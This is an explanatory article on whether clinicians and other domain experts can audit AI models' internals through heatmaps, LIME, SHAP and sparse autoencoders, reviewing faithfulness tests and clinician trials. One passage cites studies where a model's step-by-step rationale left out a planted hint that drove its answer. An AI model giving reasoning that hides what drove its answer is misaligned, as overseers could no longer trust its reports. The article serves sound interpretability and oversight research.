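# Can domain experts without machine-learning training audit a model's internals?

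## What does it mean to audit a model's internals?

An audit of an artificial-intelligence (AI) model checks the model in a structured way against stated requirements, such as being accurate enough or treating two groups of people alike. The simplest audits use only the model's answers. An audit of the model's internals examines the numbers inside the model that produced those answers, to find out whether it reaches them in a sound way. Machine-learning engineers can work with those numbers but often cannot judge whether a reason is a good one in medicine, law or banking, which radiologists, lawyers and fraud analysts often can. Researchers have therefore built displays meant to give a view of the model to such domain experts, who are skilled in the task the model performs but have no training in machine learning.

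Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish an audit from a test. A test produces observations about a system under particular conditions, while an audit requires someone to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the conclusion at stake. By that standard, producing a heatmap on an X-ray only supplies evidence, and the audit begins when someone decides what the heatmap shows.

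### Weights, activations and outputs

A model that reads chest X-rays receives each image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers in a long series of steps, called layers, and the last layer produces a label such as "pneumonia", or a probability. The multipliers are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs on many labelled images with the correct labels and adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the difference. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the intermediate results, called activations, differ from image to image.

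Model internals are the weights, the activations and anything derived from them, such as gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly. Everything the model returns to its user is output, including any explanation it writes of its own answer. The same distinction applies to models without layers. The fraud-detection system that Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, so its internals are branching rules.

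Auditors do not always get access to a model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect weights, activations and gradients and retrain the model. Grey-box access lies between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides grey-box access into levels that run from the final answer to the raw scores behind it and then back through the hidden layers.

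Access in this sense means permission to see the internals, which does little for a domain expert on its own. A hospital could give a radiologist every weight in a model, and the radiologist would learn almost nothing, because the weights aren't labeled with what they mean. The expert needs a tool that turns the numbers into a picture, a ranking or a sentence, and so depends on both the model and the tool's explanation of it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed and plausible if it convinces the reader, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

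### What the expert knows and the engineer does not

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people from novice to expert on a single scale. They distinguish formal knowledge (what textbooks teach), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools of a trade) and personal knowledge (what someone has lived through). A person can have each kind in machine learning, in the field the data come from, or in the wider social setting. An engineer may know the mathematics of training and the tricks that make it work. A physician knows symptoms and treatments, and remembers similar patients.

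Two medical cases show why the physician's part in an audit matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe models meant to identify pneumonia patients at high risk of death, which gave unreasonably low risk scores to patients with asthma. These patients routinely receive more intensive care, which the models had no information about. The correlation between asthma and lower risk was really in the data, so an engineer could have checked it and found nothing wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. Any radiologist who learns that the model depends on the drain will see the problem at once, but it remains an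 open question whether the available tools can reveal that dependence to the radiologist.

### Auditing one prediction and auditing the model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. This distinction recurs throughout the subject. An audit can check whether a single answer is right (case-level) or whether the model as a whole relies on sound cues (model-level).

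A case-level audit and a model-level audit can reach different verdicts. Suppose the pneumothorax model flags a patient who has a collapsed lung and a drain. A case-level audit should pass this answer because it is right. A model-level audit should fail the model because it relies on the drain, so it may miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need to be flagged. A sound model will still get some hard cases wrong, and a case-level audit should fail those answers even though the model passes a model-level audit.

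A model-level audit also needs different evidence, either many cases or a summary of them, because one odd highlight may be a quirk of one image. Such an audit can find faults that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that used the number would pass its accuracy test, but a list of its most influential inputs would include the number.

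### How far inside each tool reaches

Professionals meet many displays that promise to show how a model reached its answer. Some of them never touch the internals.

| Tool | What it works from | What the expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs: the model runs again on altered inputs | Scores for words, data fields or image patches |
| Linear SHAP, Deep SHAP | The model's weights or layered structure | The same kind of scores |
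| Grad-CAM | Activations of a late layer, and gradients | A coarse heatmap over the image |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, rewritten as a few active features | Features with names that someone added afterwards |
| Written rationale | Nothing inside: the rationale is itself an output | A passage of reasoning |

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to treat the model as a black box so that it would work on any model. SHAP is a family of methods, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes versions that only query the model and faster versions that exploit its structure. A fraud analyst who sees a bar chart of SHAP scores cannot tell from the chart which version produced them. Grad-CAM does use internals. It builds a heatmap from a layer's activations, weighted by gradients (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*).

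An account that reaches deeper into a model is not necessarily more accurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing activations from few features, whether or not anyone can interpret those features. A person or another model names each feature afterward by inspecting the inputs that activate it most. The paper also examines a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short English description. The description counts as good if a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this check by identifying the activation, even if it misdescribes what the activation does.

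Written rationales need the most care because they read like reports of the model's internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a model's step-by-step reasoning left out what had driven its answer, such as a hint that experimenters had planted in the question. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argues that a rationale that omits a cue may still be accurate in what it includes. On either view, a lawyer who checks the argument in a model's rationale is auditing the model's output rather than its internals, though this can be useful.

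### What counts as success

An audit tool works if people who use it catch more of the model's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the standard terms "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A study has to count both, since an expert who rejected everything would catch every error.

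Measuring a tool's contribution requires three conditions: experts who work alone, experts who see the model's prediction, and experts who see both the prediction and the explanation. Comparing the last two gives the explanation's incremental value. Without the second condition, researchers would credit the explanation with any benefit that came from the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a well-known study of anaesthesiologists for having no group that saw the model's scores without explanations. Within each condition, researchers also have to score the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong. In many experiments, experts give a first answer before they see the model's, so that researchers can distinguish an expert who abandoned a correct diagnosis from one who never had it.

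Ratings of trust, preference or satisfaction are much easier to collect, but they cannot replace any of this. A trust rating averages over cases where the model is right, when more trust helps, and cases where it is wrong, when more trust is dangerous. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 27 participants working on visual puzzles saw the model's prediction and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their self-reported confidence rose only after the explanation, which had not improved their accuracy. Tests of understanding have a similar weakness. Some ask people to guess the model's output, but Amarasinghe and colleagues cite evidence that skill at this does not predict how well explanations help with the real task.

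The choice of participants also matters, because lay people may lack the knowledge that would let a professional see that a highlighted cue makes no sense. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people.

### An invented example with 100 cases

Three equally skilled radiologists read the same 100 X-rays and decide whether each one shows a collapsed lung. The first works alone, the second sees the model's prediction, and the third sees the prediction and a heatmap. The model is wrong on 20 of the images. There are only two possible answers, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong prediction reaches the right diagnosis.

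| Condition | Right, of the 80 where the model is right | Right, of the 20 where the model is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| With prediction | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| With prediction and heatmap | 75 | 6 | 81 |

With only the prediction, the radiologist accepts 11 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 55%, and wrongly rejects 12 of the 80 correct ones, or 15%. With the heatmap added, the radiologist accepts 14 of the wrong answers, or 70%, and rejects 5 of the correct ones, or about 6%. The heatmap therefore leads to four more correct diagnoses overall, but three fewer errors caught.

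Accuracy rose because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by four to one. If *a* is the share of correct predictions that the radiologist accepts and *c* is the share of wrong ones that they catch, overall accuracy is 0.8*a* + 0.2*c*. A gain of one percentage point in *a* therefore makes up for a loss of four points in *c*, so anything that makes people agree more often tends to raise overall accuracy. A radiologist who accepted every prediction without reading it would catch no errors but would still score 80%, compared with 77% for the colleague who saw the prediction and thought about it.

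The rate of agreement is no better as a guide. A radiologist who agrees with this model 80 times out of 100 might have accepted exactly the 80 correct predictions, for a perfect score, or all 20 wrong ones and 60 of the correct ones, for a score of 60. Comparing how often the radiologist accepts correct and wrong predictions is more informative. With the prediction alone, the rates are 85% and 55%, a gap of 30 points. Adding the heatmap raises them to about 94% and 70% and narrows the gap to 24 points, which means the radiologist has become slightly worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

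An experiment with lay people found something close to this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. With the plainest display, overall accuracy was 61.8% and participants rejected 43.8% of the model's wrong advice. With the richest display, which added explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, accuracy was higher, at 66.9%, but participants rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The separate verdicts accounted for most of that fall, and the explanations alone had no measurable effect on the rejection rate.

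Whether 81 correct diagnoses are better than 77 depends on the expert's job. If all mistakes are equally harmful, patients do better with the heatmap. Often some mistakes are worse than others, which is why Amarasinghe and colleagues scored fraud analysts by the money their decisions lost rather than by accuracy. And if the hospital relies on the radiologist to check the model, the heatmap has made that check weaker.

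### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a focus on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, and counts labels, reward signals and critiques as forms of supervision. Displays of model internals may help, since a supervisor who cannot verify an answer might still recognise a bad reason for it. Their benefit is hard to measure, however, because scoring the three radiologists required an answer key that marked the model's 20 errors, and supervisors have no such key for a system more capable than themselves.

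## How do attribution maps work, and what can they get wrong?

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input influenced one prediction. It can be a heatmap over an X-ray, highlighted words in a contract, or a ranked list of data fields for a card payment. Three of the most common methods, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, each use a different definition of influence, so they can produce different maps for the same prediction even when all three are working correctly.

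### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, a family of image models. A convolutional layer slides a set of small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector, or channel, fills its own grid with activations that are high wherever its pattern appears. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. The last convolutional layer responds to larger things, such as parts of objects, and still records where they are. Grad-CAM uses that last layer, in three steps:

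1. Pick a label, such as pneumothorax, and compute the gradient of its score *y* with respect to every activation in the layer. Then average the gradients over each channel's grid, which gives the channel a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells.
2. Multiply each channel's grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell: Σ αₖAₖ.
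3. Set every negative total to zero (the ReLU function) and stretch the result over the original image.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets a total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it lights up. A cell with activations of 0 and 6 gets −1.2, which the last step turns into 0. On the map, this second cell looks the same as a cell with no activation, although it contained evidence against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other labels and keeping them made the map worse at locating the object.

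The map is coarse because it is computed on a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across, which is larger than many small lesions. The heatmap looks smooth because colours are interpolated between cells, which adds no detail.

### LIME

LIME, the black-box method, removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. For text, it removes words instead.

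In the last step, LIME uses regression to fit a weighted sum, with one coefficient per patch, that predicts the model's output from which patches are still present. The regression gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A copy at distance D gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients are the explanation, and the program usually keeps only a handful. If greying out one patch lowers the probability of pneumonia by about 0.3 whatever happens to the other patches, that patch gets a coefficient of about 0.3. A patch whose removal raises the probability gets a negative coefficient.

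Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. A weighted sum cannot describe a model whose output depends on combinations of patches, even for images close to the original. Some cues also have no specific location. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images have learned characteristics specific to that vendor, and such cues may also spread over the whole image.

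Another problem is that the copies are random, so two runs on the same image can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the explanation introduces several kinds of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features of the input, such as a patient's symptoms. The payout is the gap between the model's prediction for this case and a base value, which is its average prediction when nothing about the case is known. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how far the prediction moves as each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For feature i out of M features, the value is

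φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to split a prediction into a sum with three properties: the values add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model makes it matter more.

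In one of their examples, a patient's sickness score is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 with both. The fever's share of the 2 is its average contribution over the two orders in which the symptoms can be added. If the fever is added first, it moves the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of +5. If it is added second, it moves the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. The average is +1. The cough also gets +1, and the two shares add up to 2.

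That calculation starts from a patient with no symptoms. Suppose it starts instead from the average score at a clinic where half the patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. That average is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 3. Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so the average for patients with a fever is (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5.

| Starting point | Base value | One symptom known | Both known | Fever first | Fever second | SHAP value of fever |
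|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with no symptoms | 0 | 5 | 2 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| Average patient at the clinic | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The model and the patient are the same in both rows, but the fever raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. Both answers are correct because this patient scores higher than a healthy person and lower than the average person at the clinic. A reader therefore has to know the starting point to interpret even the sign of a SHAP value.

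Real applications add two approximations. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so a record with 30 fields has more than a billion, and software has to sample them. Most models also cannot run with fields missing, so SHAP programs fill the gaps with values from other records. They often assume that the features are independent, which can produce impossible cases such as an infant with an adult's weight. The explanation is then based partly on the model's output for those cases.

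### What the maps leave out

None of the three methods shows why a region or a field mattered. A bright patch over the heart could appear whether the model measured the heart's width or detected a pacemaker in front of it. The viewer has to supply the reason, and a cardiologist will probably draw on cardiology to do so.

Grad-CAM also leaves out anything that lowered the score, so a radiologist cannot use it to check whether the model registered evidence against a diagnosis. LIME and SHAP do show whether each feature raised or lowered the score, though with SHAP the answer depends on the baseline used for comparison.

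The maps also don't predict what would have happened if the input had been different. Fever gets +1 when measured from the healthy patient, but removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, not lower it by 1. LIME comes closer because it removes parts of the input, but in an image it leaves a grey patch rather than healthy tissue. Anyone who wants to know how the model would respond to a normal lung in that place has to give it such an image.

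### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A faithful explanation can look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen before. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. The list still matched the data, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked wrong because the model relied on irrelevant words, and it was useful for revealing that flaw.

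The opposite case, a map that is plausible but not faithful, is harder to spot. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, on ordinary photographs. The results looked strikingly like the output of some saliency methods (a saliency map is an attribution map of an image), and the outlines fell on features that seemed relevant to the model's prediction. They could not have been faithful to the model, because an edge detector has no access to any model.

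This limits what a domain expert can contribute. A radiologist can see at once whether a heatmap covers the lesion, and so judge whether the heatmap is plausible. But medical knowledge can't show whether the model used the lesion. Someone has to experiment on the model to find that out.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such experiments. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

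Plain gradients passed the tests, as did Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology. Guided Backpropagation, which draws crisp pictures by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. The signs of its scores became random almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a person viewing the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. The results therefore don't show that heatmaps in general are unreliable.

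Later work has weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object, and its maps were visibly different from those of a random network.

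Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the scrambling test. First, noisy maps score well, because a method is scored on how dissimilar its maps are before and after scrambling, and two maps of unrelated random noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Second, the test counts all similarity against a method, though some similarity is correct. The lower layers stay intact when the upper ones are scrambled. If those lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, nothing above them can use the grass, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the scrambling test.

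Researchers still run the tests but expect less from them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight scrambling as one of several diagnostics and cites its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and passing them does rule out only the crudest kind of unfaithfulness. Even "necessary" seems too strong given Binder and colleagues' work, since a good map may change only a little when the weights are scrambled. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a method rather than reject it outright.

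### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Researchers also test whether heatmaps fall on the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes, and compared seven saliency methods. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images to provide a reference. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

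The study used two scores. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the share of images on which the hottest point of the map lies inside the reference outline. Saporta and colleagues counted only images on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so wrong diagnoses did not lower the maps' scores.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. The figures below, from the July 2022 revision of the paper, compare Grad-CAM with the second group of radiologists.

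| Score | Average gap, ten findings | Gap for lung lesions | Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | Findings where it was significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 26.6% lower | 76.2% lower | 5 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 29.4% lower | 65.9% lower | 7 | 0 |

The averages are uncertain (the 95% interval for the hit-rate gap runs from 15% to 43%) and hide large differences between findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The maps did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings, as expected from a 14 × 14 grid. The radiologists were also an imperfect standard, because experts draw boundaries differently even when they agree on the diagnosis. Their best average overlap with the reference was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. The hit rate avoids most of that problem, and Grad-CAM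 never significantly beat the radiologists on it.

Overlap was better when the model was more confident, so Saporta and colleagues suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But the correlation between confidence and overlap across all ten findings was only 0.285, and auditors most need to find the mistakes a model makes confidently.

### A bad map or a bad model?

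Poor overlap can mean that the map misrepresents a model that uses the right part of the image, or that it correctly represents a model that uses the wrong part. Both can also be true at once. Saporta and colleagues call the first case the nightmare scenario, because a hospital could reject a sound model based on a faulty map. The maps are meant to reveal the second case, but overlap is poor in both, so a low score doesn't show which one has occurred.

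The network detected support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the chance that it scores a random image with a device above a random image without one), but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have relied partly on other signs that a patient was very ill, which tend to accompany tubes. The benchmark results are consistent with both explanations.

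A brain-scan study gives more reason to suspect the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify three types of brain tumour from MRI slices. It identified pituitary tumours with about 95% accuracy, but the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map was inside the tumour in only 7% of those images. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. When Akter and colleagues deleted the highlighted pixels, the network's confidence in the pituitary label fell faster than its confidence in either of the other tumour types. This would be expected if the map had found what the network was using, but they do not claim to have proved that it had.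 A second test, which restored the highlighted pixels to an empty image, gave its weakest result for pituitary tumours.

A model may be relying on a shortcut even when its heatmap overlaps well with the diseased area. The chest drain that models use as a shortcut for pneumothorax is on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a coarse heatmap can easily cover both.

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to build a model whose explanation is part of its computation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes such a model, which processes chest X-rays patch by patch. The model performed almost as well as a conventional network on the ten findings in the dataset that Saporta and colleagues released, with an average AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.908.

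### How faithful are the maps in 2026?

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to remove the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this for seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout performed best. The area under the confidence curve was 0.336 for each, compared with 0.512 when the researchers removed patches at random (lower is better), so these maps carried information about what the model used.

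The results depended on how the patches were removed. The figures above come from taking patches out of the model's computation. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, Grad-CAM and random removal scored nearly the same (0.347 and 0.355). Black squares look nothing like the scans in the training data, so the model probably reacted to the squares themselves. Which of the top two attribution methods ranked first also depended on the type of removal. These results come from one model, which classified only 57% of the test cases correctly.

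The methods' faithfulness scores did not match how their maps looked. On a malignant case, every method tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, although their scores were far apart. Grad-CAM was one of the two most faithful methods, but its map was more diffuse than the others, so a clinician choosing by eye might well have rejected it.

Training a network to produce tidier maps does not solve this. Akter and colleagues compared their ordinary network with one also trained to give consistent heatmaps when an image was flipped or cropped. The share of maps with their hottest point inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, but a radiologist shown both sets of maps would have had good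 reason to prefer the second, even though there was no consistent evidence that it was more faithful.

The results are worse for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heatmaps of the models' attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input feeds into the next step. They covered each patch of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how much the answer shifted. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation between the heatmap and the measured effect was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17. On a second dataset it was about +0.06. The highlighted regions therefore probably had almost no relation to the regions that affected the answer.

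A model called LLaVA-RAD had a better-looking correlation of +0.14, but this was because it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Its heatmap highlighted parts of an image that barely affected the answer, and a radiologist could not tell that from the heatmap.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these failures with Grad-CAM on two conventional chest X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. The contrast is weaker than they suggest. For one classifier, restoring pixels in the map's order of importance gave a score of 0.690, against 0.666 for random order. The hottest point of its map was inside the outline 37.5% of the time, no better than the best of the MedGemma maps. These results give Grad-CAM some support on conventional classifiers, but not enough to assume that the map for a particular patient is faithful.

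Developers could report such measurements for each product so that experts could take them into account, but published studies rarely include them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

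## Do heatmaps help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis?

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their medical AI models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This request is based on the assumption that clinicians who see a model reasoning badly will stop trusting its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a randomized trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They trained models to be wrong in a known way and gave half of the clinicians heatmaps that showed the fault, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

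### A model that took old age for pneumonia

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). They diagnosed two patients on their own. For six more, they also saw a model's predictions, and a random half of the clinicians saw heatmaps as well. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of those six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three.

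One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heatmap for one patient's X-ray highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, because low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

These conditions were favourable for a heatmap because the misleading cue was easy to tell apart from the disease. The highlights were on bone, while pneumonia would have been in the lungs. A chest drain is harder to tell apart from a collapsed lung because it lies beside it.

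| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Jabbour and colleagues estimated that heatmaps improved clinicians' performance on the biased cases by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the improvement could easily be chance. At the upper end of the interval, the heatmaps would have undone more than half of the harm the biased model caused, and at the lower end they would have added to it. The heatmaps clearly did not make the biased model safe to use, since clinicians who had them still did 9.1 points worse than with no model.

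The trial scored the clinicians' diagnoses rather than their judgments of the model, so it tested an audit of individual cases. It does not show whether the same clinicians would have rejected the model after seeing fifty heatmaps that highlighted bones.

### Boxes and similar cases

None of these professions specializes in reading X-rays, and a diffuse heatmap is hard to interpret. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested clearer displays on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America summarizes the study in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first unaided and then with advice from an AI assistant that was right three times out of four. Some of the advice came with a box around the suspicious area, which the researchers call a local explanation. The rest came with similar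 X-rays from earlier patients, which they call a global explanation.

| Physicians' accuracy | With a box | With similar X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes raised accuracy only when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis about a quarter of the time with either display, with no evidence of a difference between the two. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so overall accuracy was still higher with boxes, at roughly 75.5% against 70.5%. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box and agreed with it sooner, even when it was wrong.

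RSNA describes no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two explanations but cannot show whether either made physicians better or worse at catching errors than the advice alone. The assistant was also simulated. The researchers made the boxes tighter when its stated confidence was high, but did not derive them from a working model's activations or gradients. The results show how physicians respond when a display marks a location, which is only part of a real heatmap's purpose.

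*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 92 radiologists read 15 mammography examinations with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. The radiologists received no explanation of the suggestions, a partial one or an extensive one. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on the wrong suggestions, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of how clinicians evaluate such tools. In a second experiment, encouraging a positive, negative, ambivalent or neutral attitude to AI beforehand also had little effect. Across 2,760 decisions in the two experiments, the radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong.

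The explanations in this study were also handmade. A person drawing a heatmap for a wrong suggestion will probably highlight a plausible region, while a real model's heatmap might highlight an obviously irrelevant one. The study may therefore understate how much real heatmaps can help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used real explanations in *Fool Me Once?* and measured how good each one was. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images. For each image, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose images on which the model was right 70% of the time.

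Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The same image classifier made the suggestions in all four conditions, though participants believed they were using four different models. A text generator attached to the classifier and trained on sentences from real radiology reports produced the written explanations.

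Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation's clinical content was correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations, and named each combination after its effect on the reader.

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | "Revealing": the error is easier to spot | "Misleading": readers are more likely to agree with the error |
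| Right advice | "Confusing": readers do worse than with no explanation | "Convincing": readers do better |

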